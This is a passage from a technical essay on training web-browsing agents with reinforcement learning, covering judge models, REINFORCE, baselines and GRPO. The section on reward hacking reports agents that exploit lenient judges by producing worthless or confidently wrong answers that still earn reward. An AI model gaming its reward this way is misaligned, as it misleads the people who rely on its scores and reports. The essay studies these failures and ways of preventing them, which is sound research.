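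Reusing the same successes is a more likely cause than repeating the same tasks. At the untrained model's success rates, 1,000 attempts produce about 120 successes on the hard-biased mix and about 280 under uniform sampling. The trainer uses a fixed number of samples per round, so it has to reuse each success more than twice as often with the hard-biased mix.

A result in *AsyncWebRL* also points this way. Bai and colleagues trained two agents with a similar success-only rule but different learning rates. The agent with the lower rate did better on the training tasks and markedly worse on the test set. Bai and colleagues suspect that it overfit because it made many small updates on a slowly changing stock of successes, though they did not run a controlled test of this. If they are right, adding easy tasks helped mainly by supplying more fresh successes, and a better way of weighting attempts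 might make hard tasks useful again. They say that a better loss function could solve the problem in principle.

Training on uniformly sampled tasks beat training on easy tasks alone by 1.3 points. Bai and colleagues credit the medium and hard tasks, which make up about a fifth of the uniform mix, and point to a clearer advantage on the medium test tasks. But there are only about 180 medium test tasks, so each score on them has a standard error of about 3 points.

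The largest gain between neighbouring runs, from 38.2% to 42.9%, came from giving the agent fewer steps in training. An attempt that runs out of steps counts as a failure, so success-only REINFORCE drops it from the training data. A tighter limit therefore removes the successes that took the longest. Bai and colleagues consider these poor training examples because the agent succeeded only after a long stretch of unproductive steps. Removing them concentrates the updates on the early actions that mattered.

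The REINFORCE update supports this reading because it adds one term for every action in a success, so a long success counts for more than a short one. Suppose 80 successes take 5 steps each and 20 take 15 steps each. The long ones are a fifth of the successes but supply 300 of the 700 actions the model learns from, or 43%, and a 10-step limit would remove all of these long successes.

Under a tight limit, the agent can never learn from a task that needs more steps than it is allowed. The risk is greatest for tasks that ask for few facts but take a long route, such as finding a single opening time deep in a council website, because they count as easy and get only 10 steps. Bai and colleagues nevertheless saw improvement at all three difficulty levels. They tried only these two sets of limits, so the best setting could be tighter still or somewhere in between.

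### How firm the differences are

For a success rate near 40% on 1,167 tasks, the standard error (the typical error due to which tasks were sampled) is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,167), or about 1.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2 points, so a difference has to reach about 4 points to pass the usual 95% threshold.

The gain from 26.2% to 42.9% is more than eight standard errors. Among the individual changes between runs, only the shorter step limit passes the threshold, at 2.3 standard errors. The difference is 1.8 standard errors for restoring the removed topics, 1.2 for replacing the hard-biased mix with easy tasks, and 0.6 for moving from easy tasks to uniform sampling.

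These figures are somewhat pessimistic because all runs used the same test tasks. If two agents fail mostly on the same tasks, the difference between their scores is less noisy than the calculation assumes. A task-by-task comparison would show how much less.

Other sources of error work in the opposite direction. Training is random, since two runs with identical settings attempt different tasks and draw different actions. The hard-biased setting is the only one that Bai and colleagues ran twice. Its score of 34.5% has a half-range of 0.4 points, so the two runs were about 0.8 points apart. In *AsyncWebRL*, they cite this closeness as a reason to train only once per setting. But two runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and neither used the setting that reached 42.9%.

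Every score in the table of runs is also the highest point on the agent's test curve during training. Choosing the best moment using the test tasks inflates the result. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 40% and ten measurements each had an independent error of 1 point, the highest would be about 41.5% on average. Bai and colleagues smoothed the curves they plotted, which reduces such chance highs. But the vertical axis labels on their overall plot stop at 40, which suggests that 42.9% is an unsmoothed reading.

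The inflation affects all the trained agents, so it matters less for comparisons between them. It matters more for the gain over the untrained model, whose 26.2% is not a peak. Picking the best version of each agent on a separate set of tasks, then scoring it once on the test set, would remove the problem.

Live websites and small changes in setup can move a score as much as a training choice does. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out longer reasoning, scored 28.2% on this test set in *WebGym* and 32.0% in *AsyncWebRL*, with no training in either case. This 3.8-point difference is larger than any step in the table except the last.

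The closest thing to a repeat of the main result is also in *AsyncWebRL*. Bai and colleagues trained the same Instruct model with RAFT++, another rule that learns only from successes, in a faster system where attempts and updates overlap. It peaked at 39.3%, 3.6 points below the *WebGym* figure. They attribute the shortfall to the corrections such a system needs when attempts come from slightly older versions of the model. RAFT++ also differs from REINFORCE in giving each successful attempt the same total weight however many steps it took. The replication is not independent, since most of the researchers worked on both projects and the judge was the same. Still, a different training system and a slightly different rule produced a gain of 13.1 points over the untrained model.

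## Who decides that a task succeeded, and what if the judge is wrong?

In *WebGym*, a judge built on GPT-4o decides whether each attempt succeeded. Bai and colleagues describe no other judge, so the same one presumably produced both the training rewards and the 42.9% test score. If it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the agent learns to repeat the mistake, and its test score rises too.

### Why web tasks rarely have an answer key

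In mathematics, a program can often compare the agent's answer with a stored one, but few collections of web tasks come with stored answers. Bai and colleagues give BrowseComp and GAIA-Web as examples that do, and these two supplied only about 1,350 of the nearly 300,000 tasks in *WebGym*. Where a stored answer exists, it overrides the judge.

A stored answer would not work for most other tasks. Some answers change over time, such as the price in the AirPods task. Some requests have many right answers, such as finding a sofa under a certain price, and others have only an end state, such as adding something to a basket.

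Programs can check end states on self-hosted sites, but someone has to write rules for each task and foresee every valid way to complete it. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 rollouts from five benchmarks and compared these labels with those from the benchmarks' own rules. Of the attempts the rules accepted, 83.8% had really succeeded (precision), but the rules accepted only 55.9% of the real successes (recall). For example, an agent asked to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone may choose a valid listing that the rule's author did not think of.

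### How WebGym's judge reaches a verdict

For tasks without a stored answer, GPT-4o works through these steps:

1. Before any attempt, it writes the task's rubric of facts. The prompt forbids facts that the task does not mention. A request for a harbour office's contact details counts as one fact, because separate facts for telephone, email and address would fail an agent whenever the office lists no email address.
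2. After the attempt, it looks at each screenshot and answers yes or no to whether the image contains anything relevant. The prompt tells it to answer yes when in doubt, so this step removes little more than detours and advertisements.
3. It takes the facts one by one and decides whether the remaining screenshots confirm each of them. The prompt tells it to ignore the agent's answer here.
4. It checks the agent's answer against the screenshots. Every name, number or date in the answer must be visible in one of them. An agent that remembers the right price from its original training, without having seen it on the site, fails.
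5. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

In one published example, the task asked which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. The judge accepted the answer when given only the task description, but when given the rubric, it rejected the answer for lacking a reason for each food group. A human annotator also marked the attempt as a failure.

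The published prompts tell the judge to check whether the screenshots show the facts (step 3) and support the answer (step 4), but not whether the answer contains the facts. An agent that visited both AirPods pages and then answered "Apple lists both models" could therefore pass. In the Whole30 example, however, the judge did compare the answer with the request, so there may have been more than one version of the prompts.

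### The check against human labels

Bai and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 80 attempts, 10 at each difficulty from one to six facts and about 5 at each from seven to ten. They chose the attempts so that the judge had accepted nearly half. They also tried two smaller models as judges and tested all three with and without the rubric.

The rubric raised accuracy and precision for all three models. It lowered recall slightly for Qwen3-VL-8B and more for GPT-4o, because some rubrics were too strict. Bai and colleagues consider this worthwhile, since they would rather miss some real successes than train on false ones.

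Eighty attempts are too few to measure the judge's precision closely. With about 40 accepted attempts, a precision of 85% would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Hard tasks are also overrepresented, making up a quarter of the sample but only about 3% of the training set. The sample overstates recall because it contains too few rejected attempts, which is where missed successes are found. The judge rejected only about half of the sample, but in training it rejects about three quarters of the untrained agent's attempts.

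A judge tuned on a small sample can seem much more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), on agents that improve themselves using a judge's feedback, describes a judge tuned to match human labels on 80% of a 15-directory subset. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched 51.9%.

### What a wrong verdict does to training

Suppose the agent succeeds in 26% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 80% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 208 of the 260 successes and 74 of the 740 failures. The agent is then trained to imitate these 282 attempts, 26% of which are failures.

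This is hard to see from the usual summary figures. The judge is right about 874 of the 1,000 attempts (87.4%), and it reports a success rate of 28.2%, close to the true 26%.

The share of false successes depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds:

| True success rate | Real successes accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Failures accepted, per 1,000 attempts | False share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
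| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 11% | 88 | 89 | 50% |
| 26% | 208 | 74 | 26% |
| 43% | 344 | 57 | 14% |

If the judge makes errors at the same rate on all tasks, hard tasks give the worst training data. But the judge in *WebGym* is probably stricter on hard tasks, because it has more facts to check. The untrained agent scored 0.0% on roughly a hundred hard test tasks, whereas a judge that accepted 10% of failures would have passed about ten of them.

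False successes do less damage than the table suggests if they are random. With a true success rate of s, the judge accepts a share of 0.8 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.7 × s. Each one-point rise in s therefore raises the accepted share by 0.7 points, so REINFORCE still pushes in the right direction on average, but only 70% as strongly and with more noise. In the earlier example of the "Compare" button, the average push would be 0.112 instead of 0.16.

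This result holds only if every failure has the same chance of fooling the judge. If a confident wrong answer fools the judge more often than an obvious failure does, REINFORCE makes confident wrong answers more common.

If the agent trains only on successful attempts, a missed success just wastes an attempt. It does more harm when the trainer subtracts a baseline from the reward. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at one task, two succeed, and the trainer subtracts the average reward of the five, as GRPO does. If the judge is right about all five, the average is 0.4 and each success has a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the judge misses one success, the average drops to 0.2 and the missed attempt has a weight of −0.2, so the update makes the actions that solved the task less likely.

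A strict judge therefore suits the learning rule in *WebGym* better than it would suit GRPO. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that predict how an environment responds to actions, one of the judge-based rewards barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good outputs.

### How often judges disagree with people

Kar and colleagues report that their GPT-4o judge agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time. This is almost exactly the accuracy of the hypothetical judge above, so a quarter of the training data could be mislabeled.

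Lù and colleagues measured the precision of 12 judges based on language models. The best reached 69.8%, so about 30% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Some of these cases were ambiguous, since two experts who labelled the same attempts agreed on 89.3% of them. Later judges score a little higher on the same data. Yang and colleagues report 72.8% for a judge they trained, although the data lacks the browser messages that their judge normally receives.

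A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so the rates at which it accepts failures and misses successes carry over better from one agent to another. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured both rates on 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, using human labels. They compared two common judges with their own Universal Verifier, which also writes a rubric from the task alone but then rates every screenshot against every criterion, so that each criterion gets its own evidence. The last column below applies the measured rates to an agent that truly succeeds 26% of the time.

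| Judge | Model behind it | Failures accepted | Successes missed | False share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 66% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 49% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 56% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 51% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 25% |

With a stronger model, both existing judges accepted fewer failures but missed more successes. The effect was larger on a second set of 140 attempts, where switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it accepted from 45% to 10% and raised the share of successes it missed from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures and missed 32% of successes on the same set.

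These rates are rough. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts were real successes, and Rosset and colleagues were testing their own design. The human labels are uncertain too. When annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. If people overlook failures at first, a lenient judge can look better than it is because it agrees with them.

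### Reward hacking against a weak judge

Reward hacking is when training raises the reward without improving the behaviour the reward was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues saw it when they trained agents with three different judges.

Their default judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received the task, the agent's answer, three recent screenshots and a log of all actions and browser messages. To avoid the cost of calling it, they also distilled it into an 8-billion-parameter model, using its verdicts and reasoning on 12,500 of their agents' rollouts. On 500 other rollouts, the distilled judge's verdict matched GPT-4.1's 89.8% of the time. No people labelled these rollouts, so the figure doesn't measure how often either judge was right.

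In one published example, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It searched with the site's location set to Quincy, Washington, and named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The distilled judge rejected the answer because the screenshots showed that the agent had searched only in Quincy.

The agent trained with the distilled judge averaged 68.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But with the distilled judge, it scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. The WebVoyager gap is about two standard errors, so it could be real or due to chance.

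The third judge was Qwen3-VL-8B without any tuning. The agent trained with it reached a higher training reward than the agents trained with the other judges but succeeded on substantially fewer test tasks, so choosing by training reward alone would have selected the worst agent. The distilled judge has the same number of parameters, so size alone can't explain the failure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simpler setting, where an untuned vision-language model judged a robot assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

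GPT-4.1 also produced the test scores in the comparison of judges, so those scores would not show whether an agent had exploited weaknesses in GPT-4.1. The benchmark scores are better evidence because they come from judges built on GPT-4o and o4-mini.

Yang and colleagues do not say which failures the untuned judge rewarded. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this question on maths problems. They trained a small language model with GRPO, using only another model's verdicts as the reward. Model judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers defined exposure as how often the small model produced it before training multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

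The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first worthless answer to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

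Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When nearly every attempt in a group fails, a false success scores far above the group's average. Its weight was about 2.6 times what it would have been on easy problems.

The untouched model produced these answers only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce them. Without that fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 updates, which limits what the experiment can show about ordinary training.

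Web agents probably produce failures that look much like successes without anyone planting them. Of the 100 failed attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, 27 failed because of limits in reasoning or knowledge, typically a shopping or search attempt that met most of the user's constraints but overlooked one. Such failures are common, so a judge that accepts even a modest share of them could often reward the agent for failing.

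Reward hacking could explain part of the gain in *WebGym*, but probably not all of it. If the judge accepts 80% of successes and 10% of failures, as in the earlier calculation, the judged scores of 26.2% and 42.9% correspond to true success rates of about 23% and 47%. If the agent had not improved at all, the judge would have had to accept 32% of failures after training to produce the higher score. A rise from 10% to 32% seems unlikely for a judge that checks every fact and every claim, but a smaller rise could account for some of the gain. Human labels on attempts from before and after training would resolve the question, but Bai and colleagues do not say which stage of training their 80 labelled attempts came from.

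Researchers have tried several ways to make judges harder to fool:

- WebRL trains its judge on rollouts from the agent's current version, so that the judge sees new kinds of failure as they appear. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, credits this with reducing the mismatch that agents exploit. The distilled judge of Yang and colleagues may benefit for a similar reason.
- ProRe, another system in the survey, sends an agent back into the live environment to check the result, for instance by opening a page that should have changed.
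- *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) keeps the judge model fixed and rewrites its rubric using attempts with known outcomes. The target is the polished failure, such as an agent that confirms a booking after the booking has returned an error.

Each of the three needs fresh labels, a state that can be inspected afterwards, or known outcomes, and open web tasks often lack these. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable during long training as an open problem.

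### Blocked pages

A judge can be right that a task failed and still give a misleading training signal, as when an agent finds the right product but the shop then shows a CAPTCHA. Training only on successful attempts discards this attempt and skews the training data towards sites that admit bots.

With a baseline, the trainer also discourages good actions. If five attempts at a task are equally competent but the site blocks two, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 as the baseline gives each blocked attempt a weight of −0.6.

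Bai and colleagues use a separate GPT-4o prompt to tell attempts that websites blocked from the agent's own errors, and build their list of sites to avoid from the results. Yang and colleagues can remove attempts from the update when the judge times out or the browser infrastructure fails. They also train only on tasks with mixed results, which excludes sites that blocked every attempt but not sites that blocked only some.

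Kar and colleagues let their judge return a third verdict, "website failure", and discard the attempts that receive it. The judge may use this verdict only if the agent was making reasonable progress. The signs it looks for include repeated waiting and repeated actions that have no effect, but a confused agent can also produce these. A mislabelled attempt does not get the negative weight of an ordinary failure, so training could gradually favour stalling over other ways of failing. Kar and colleagues do not report this happening, and since they replay or generate their sites locally, outages should be rarer than on the live web.

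Rosset and colleagues score each attempt twice, once for how well the agent acted and once for whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that reaches the right product but meets a login wall gets full marks on the first score and fails the second. On Online-Mind2Web, an agent built on GPT-5 acted well enough in 64.9% of its attempts but achieved the user's goal in only 48.6%. They attribute such gaps mainly to the websites. A trainer that rewards only the outcome would treat attempts that fail because of the website as if the agent had made a mistake.

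## Why are the updates noisy, and what do baselines and group comparisons change?

A batch of attempts gives only an estimate of the REINFORCE update, and the estimate can be far off. In the earlier example, the model clicks "Compare" with probability 0.2 and makes ten attempts. The push on the logit averages 0.16, but 9% of batches contain four successes and give 0.32, twice the average, while others contain none and give no push.

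The variance of the gradient estimate measures this spread as the average squared difference between one batch's estimate and the average over all possible batches. With N independent attempts in a batch, the variance is N times smaller than with one, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) is √N times smaller. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

### How many attempts a reliable update takes

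Consider a toy task with several steps, every one of which must be right. Each step t has its own logit, and the model gets the step right with probability p. The success rate J is the product of these probabilities. A failed attempt contributes nothing to the update. A successful one has the right action at every step, so it always adds the same amount, 1 − p, to each step's logit. The estimate is therefore a fixed list of numbers multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded, and its relative error is the relative error of that share:

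relative error = √((1 − J) / (J × N))

The untrained agent in *WebGym* has a success rate of J = 0.26, and estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 285 attempts. At J = 0.01, the same precision takes 9,900 attempts.

In the toy task, noise affects only the size of the update, never its direction. Real attempts also contain choices that make no difference to the outcome, such as whether a thought begins "I will" or "Let me". When Yang and colleagues began reinforcement learning, their agent's attempts averaged about 10,900 tokens, few of which can have affected the outcome. REINFORCE raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt. The updates from irrelevant tokens cancel out over many attempts, but within a single batch they move the model in random directions.

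No trainer makes 285 attempts at one task before each update. Yang and colleagues make 240, spread over 48 tasks. This works because the same habits help on many tasks and the errors of many small updates partly cancel. Bai and colleagues did not measure the variance of their updates, but they suggest that their tighter step limit worked partly by reducing it. That is plausible, since shorter attempts contain fewer irrelevant choices.

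### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

A baseline b is a reference value that the trainer subtracts from the reward R, so each attempt is weighted by its advantage, R − b. If b is the agent's usual success rate on the task, a success counts as better than expected and a failure as worse.

The subtraction adds a term −b × ∇log π(a) for every action a. To find its average effect, weight the term by the probability of each action and add up:

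−b × Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = −b × Σ ∇π(a) = −b × ∇(Σ π(a)) = −b × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the rule π × ∇log π = ∇π, as in the derivation of REINFORCE. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The same cancellation is why imitating all ten attempts equally gave an average push of zero in the "Compare" example.

The proof has two conditions. The baseline must not depend on the action it helps score, although it may depend on the task and on everything before that action. The actions must also come from the model being trained, because otherwise the weights in the sum are wrong. Williams's running average of past rewards meets the first condition, as does a separate average for each task.

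### When a baseline reduces the noise

An unchanged average says nothing about the spread, and a baseline can make the spread worse. For a single decisive action, such as clicking "Compare", the variance from one attempt is

p × (1 − p) × (b − (1 − p))²

At p = 0.2, the variance is 0.102 without a baseline and 0.058 with the mean reward (0.2) as the baseline. At p = 0.8, using the mean reward (0.8) as the baseline raises the variance ninefold, from 0.0064 to 0.058.

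A baseline can make updates noisier. Suppose a model clicks "Compare", the correct button, 80% of the time. Without a baseline, each success pushes the model toward "Compare" by 0.2 and each failure has no effect. With a baseline of 0.8, each success pushes it by 0.04 and each failure by 0.64. The average push is 0.16 in both cases, but with the baseline most of it comes from the 20% of attempts that fail.

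When a single action decides the reward, the formula gives an ideal baseline of 1 − p, where p is the probability of choosing the right action. With that baseline, every attempt produces exactly the right update. The mean reward is p, and using it as the baseline reduces variance only when p is below two thirds. The same threshold applies to each step of the toy task. If an agent gets each of 13 necessary steps right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about a quarter of its attempts, and the mean-reward baseline more than triples the variance at every step compared with no baseline.

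For choices that don't affect the outcome, the variance of the update without a baseline is proportional to the success rate J, because every success pushes them in a random direction. With the mean reward as the baseline, the variance is proportional to J × (1 − J), which is always smaller.

| Type of choice | Success rate | Variance without baseline | Variance with mean reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
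| Decisive action | 20% | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| Decisive action | 80% | 0.0064 | 0.058 |
| Irrelevant choice between two equally likely options | 20% | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Irrelevant choice between two equally likely options | 80% | 0.200 | 0.040 |

When an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, a baseline removes three times as much noise from one irrelevant choice as it adds to the decisive one. Web agents make far more irrelevant choices than decisive ones, so a baseline probably reduces total noise on tasks they often solve.

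Subtracting the average reward J helps much less on hard tasks, where the reward is nearly always 0 and J is therefore close to 0. At J = 0.26, the subtraction reduces the variance from irrelevant choices by 26%, which is equivalent to making about 35% more attempts. At J = 0.01, it reduces that variance by 1%.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Using a task's mean reward as the baseline requires estimating that mean, and the simplest way is to attempt the task several times. In leave-one-out REINFORCE, each attempt's baseline is the average reward of the other attempts in its group. If two of five attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The baseline excludes the attempt's own reward, so the proof above applies. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) extends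 the method to agents that take many steps by giving every action in an attempt the advantage of the whole attempt.

Subtracting the average of the whole group, including the attempt itself, gives 0.6 and −0.4 in the same example, which are 4/5 of the leave-one-out values. For a group of G attempts, the factor is (G − 1)/G, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the group's average μ and then divides by its standard deviation σ:

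Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. The seven failures' advantages add up to −2.65, which balances the success. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

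For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update from a mixed group is

σ × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

GRPO takes the average log-probability gradient of a group's successful attempts and subtracts the average for its failed attempts. The update therefore moves the agent away from what the failed attempts did and towards what the successful ones did, and its size depends on how evenly the group is split between them. Success-only REINFORCE uses only the average over successes, so if every attempt starts by dismissing a cookie banner, it strengthens that step each time an attempt succeeds. In GRPO the step contributes to both averages and largely cancels.

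### What the division by the standard deviation does

Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, changes the size of the update from σ² to σ. A group with four successes in eight has σ = 0.5, and a group with one success in eight has σ = 0.331. The second group's update is therefore 66% as large as the first's with the division and 44% as large without it. This shifts training towards tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves, although evenly split groups still give the largest updates.

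The shift also changes the objective that the average update follows, from the success rate p to 2 × arcsin(√p), as earlier theoretical work had shown for large groups. Under the new objective, raising a task's success rate from 5% to 6% counts about 2.2 times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops the division. Its advantages then equal those of leave-one-out REINFORCE up to a constant factor.

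Whether the bias does harm is less clear. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with a single parameter, using a realistic spread of difficulties and groups of eight. GRPO raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. But in this simulation, learning on one problem could not affect another, and the rewards were always correct. On the web, a lone success on a hard task is the success most likely to be a judge's mistake, and GRPO gives it the largest weight in its group.

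The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing advantages by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable. The small groups used for web agents limit this danger, because no normalized advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2 for a group of five.

### Long attempts and the second bias

Liu and colleagues identified another bias, related to response length. GRPO averages each response's loss over its tokens, so each token in a failed response of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed response of 100 tokens. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones, and failures grow longer. Among successful responses, the same averaging favours short ones.

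Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with both methods. Responses got longer in both runs, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers, with about the same accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the change when responses get longer while accuracy stays flat.

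A web agent's rollout length depends on the number of steps and the number of tokens in each step. Yang and colleagues do not divide by the number of steps, because that would weaken the signal from long, hard tasks. They do average over the tokens within a step, so a long thought in a failed attempt gets a smaller penalty per token. Their agent's text per step grew during training, which they interpret as useful reasoning because the growth was concentrated in steps such as diagnosing a blocked page. The length bias could also have contributed, and they did not train a version without it. Kar and colleagues trained their agent with Dr. GRPO.

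### Negative gradients and clipping

Any attempt with a negative advantage lowers the probability of its actions, including the sensible ones. This is the main practical difference from success-only REINFORCE, which does not update on failed attempts.

Clipping limits how far a noisy advantage can move a token's probability. Suppose ρ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the agent produced it, and A is its advantage. The token then contributes the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A to the objective, where clip(ρ) is ρ confined to a range, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.8 to 1.28. If the token's original probability was 0.5, the trainer stops lowering it at 0.4 when the advantage is negative and stops raising it at 0.64 when the advantage is positive.

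The limit applies to one batch at a time. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so a token that keeps appearing in failures can lose another 20%, and after ten such batches it would have about a tenth of its original probability. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, when every ratio is 1, so it matters only when trainers make more than one update from the same batch.

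The form of clipping can decide whether training works. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared nine variants of GRPO on text-based agent tasks, including a simulated web shop. Schemes that keep updating tokens whose ratio is already out of range led to collapse, while computing and clipping one ratio for the whole response gave steady improvement. The standard GRPO runs also depended on other safeguards. On ALFWorld, a household simulation, a penalty for drifting away from the original model added 18 points to the success rate, and a warm start on the model's own successful attempts added 21.

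### Discarding groups with identical outcomes

A group in which every attempt has the same outcome costs as much browser time as any other and contributes nothing to a GRPO update. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate on the task | Groups of 4 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 77% | 66% |
| 26% | 30% | 22% | 9% |
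| 50% | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 43% |

Kar and colleagues use groups of four and Yang and colleagues groups of five, so tasks that their agents rarely solve usually contribute nothing to the update. Larger groups help only up to a point. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that a language model had attempted 64 times each, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. About 11% of the problems were solved in all 64 attempts or in none, so any group drawn from those attempts would be uniform.

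The usual remedy, known as dynamic sampling, is to discard uniform groups and collect more. Yang and colleagues continue until they have 48 mixed groups. When they instead collected a fixed number of groups and kept them all, training reward and test success rate became noticeably less stable, and the agent improved more slowly. They attribute this to the number of useful groups varying between updates, which makes some updates much noisier than others.

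They also credit discarding with creating a natural curriculum of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. GRPO mostly creates this curriculum without discarding, since groups with uniform rewards have no effect on the update either way. Discarding adds a steady number of useful groups but requires extra attempts. Their two training stages, of 90 and 50 iterations, used 33,600 attempts in mixed groups. If the 54,000 attempts they report collecting cover both stages, the trainer discarded about 38% of them. If they cover only the first stage, the figure is 60%.

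The ablation did not hold the number of attempts fixed, so part of the benefit may come from having more data in each update. The same concern applies to a result from Wang and colleagues, in which raising the retry limit of their dynamic-sampling method from two to three added 22 points on ALFWorld. More retries presumably also meant more attempts.

### Was WebGym right to leave the baseline out?

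Bai and colleagues expected that a baseline would only improve their results, but omitted it because training was more stable with positive weights alone. The calculations above support this expectation only in part. On easy test tasks, their agent's success rate rose from 32.5% to 50.9%. A baseline for each task would have cut the noise from irrelevant choices on such tasks by about a third at the start of training and half at the end. On hard tasks it would have done almost nothing. It could also have added noise at decisive steps that the agent usually gets right.

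Their concern about stability is stronger than it first appears, because the trainer reuses attempts from the last four iterations without correcting for their age. With positive weights, an old success pulls the model back towards something that once worked, but with negative weights, an old failure keeps pushing down actions that the model may have almost stopped taking. If an action had a probability of 0.3 when the agent failed and has 0.05 now, weighting by the ratio of current to old probability would shrink its push to a sixth, but *WebGym* does not use this ratio. Adding a baseline safely would probably have meant adding ratios and clipping too.

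Estimating a baseline from groups would also have reduced the variety of tasks. For the same number of attempts, groups of five cover a fifth as many tasks, and Bai and colleagues attribute much of their success to training on a broad range of them. A running average over all tasks would avoid this problem, but it is a cruder baseline because it penalizes failure on a hopeless task as much as failure on an easy one.

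The best evidence that negative weights can work on live websites is that Yang and colleagues' GRPO agent did far better than their success-only agent. The success-only agent also lacked dynamic sampling, so the baseline, the negative weights and dynamic sampling could each explain the gap. Leaving the baseline out was reasonable for a recipe without clipping, but it probably reduced performance somewhat compared with a more carefully controlled method.

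### The missing comparison

I found no direct comparison of plain REINFORCE, leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO on web agents, although one may exist. The closest results each cover part of the question.

*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) compares leave-one-out REINFORCE with GRPO on finding the right element in a screenshot, a skill that web agents need at every step. They averaged 65.7% and 65.3% over three benchmarks, a difference too small to favour either. But this is a single-step task, without the long attempts and late rewards that make web training noisy. Wang and colleagues tested multi-step tasks, but all nine of their methods include the division by the standard deviation, so the results do not show whether it helps.

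*Long-MDR* (2026) provides evidence that leave-one-out REINFORCE can handle long attempts. It used the method to train a 9-billion-parameter research agent that can take up to 50 turns in testing. The agent ranked first among agents of similar size on five of six benchmarks. The competing agents also differ in their training data and tools, so the result does not show how much the learning rule contributed.

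Among visual web agents, Kar and colleagues used what amounts to leave-one-out REINFORCE with clipping, and Yang and colleagues used GRPO with its division by the group's standard deviation. Both agents improved substantially, but their starting models, websites, judges and warm starts all differed, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about which rule is better.

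## Which of the many steps earned the reward?

The task reward comes once, after the last step, and REINFORCE applies it equally to every action in the rollout. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer. Bai and colleagues report an average of 13.2 steps in *WebGym*.

### A success with a detour in it

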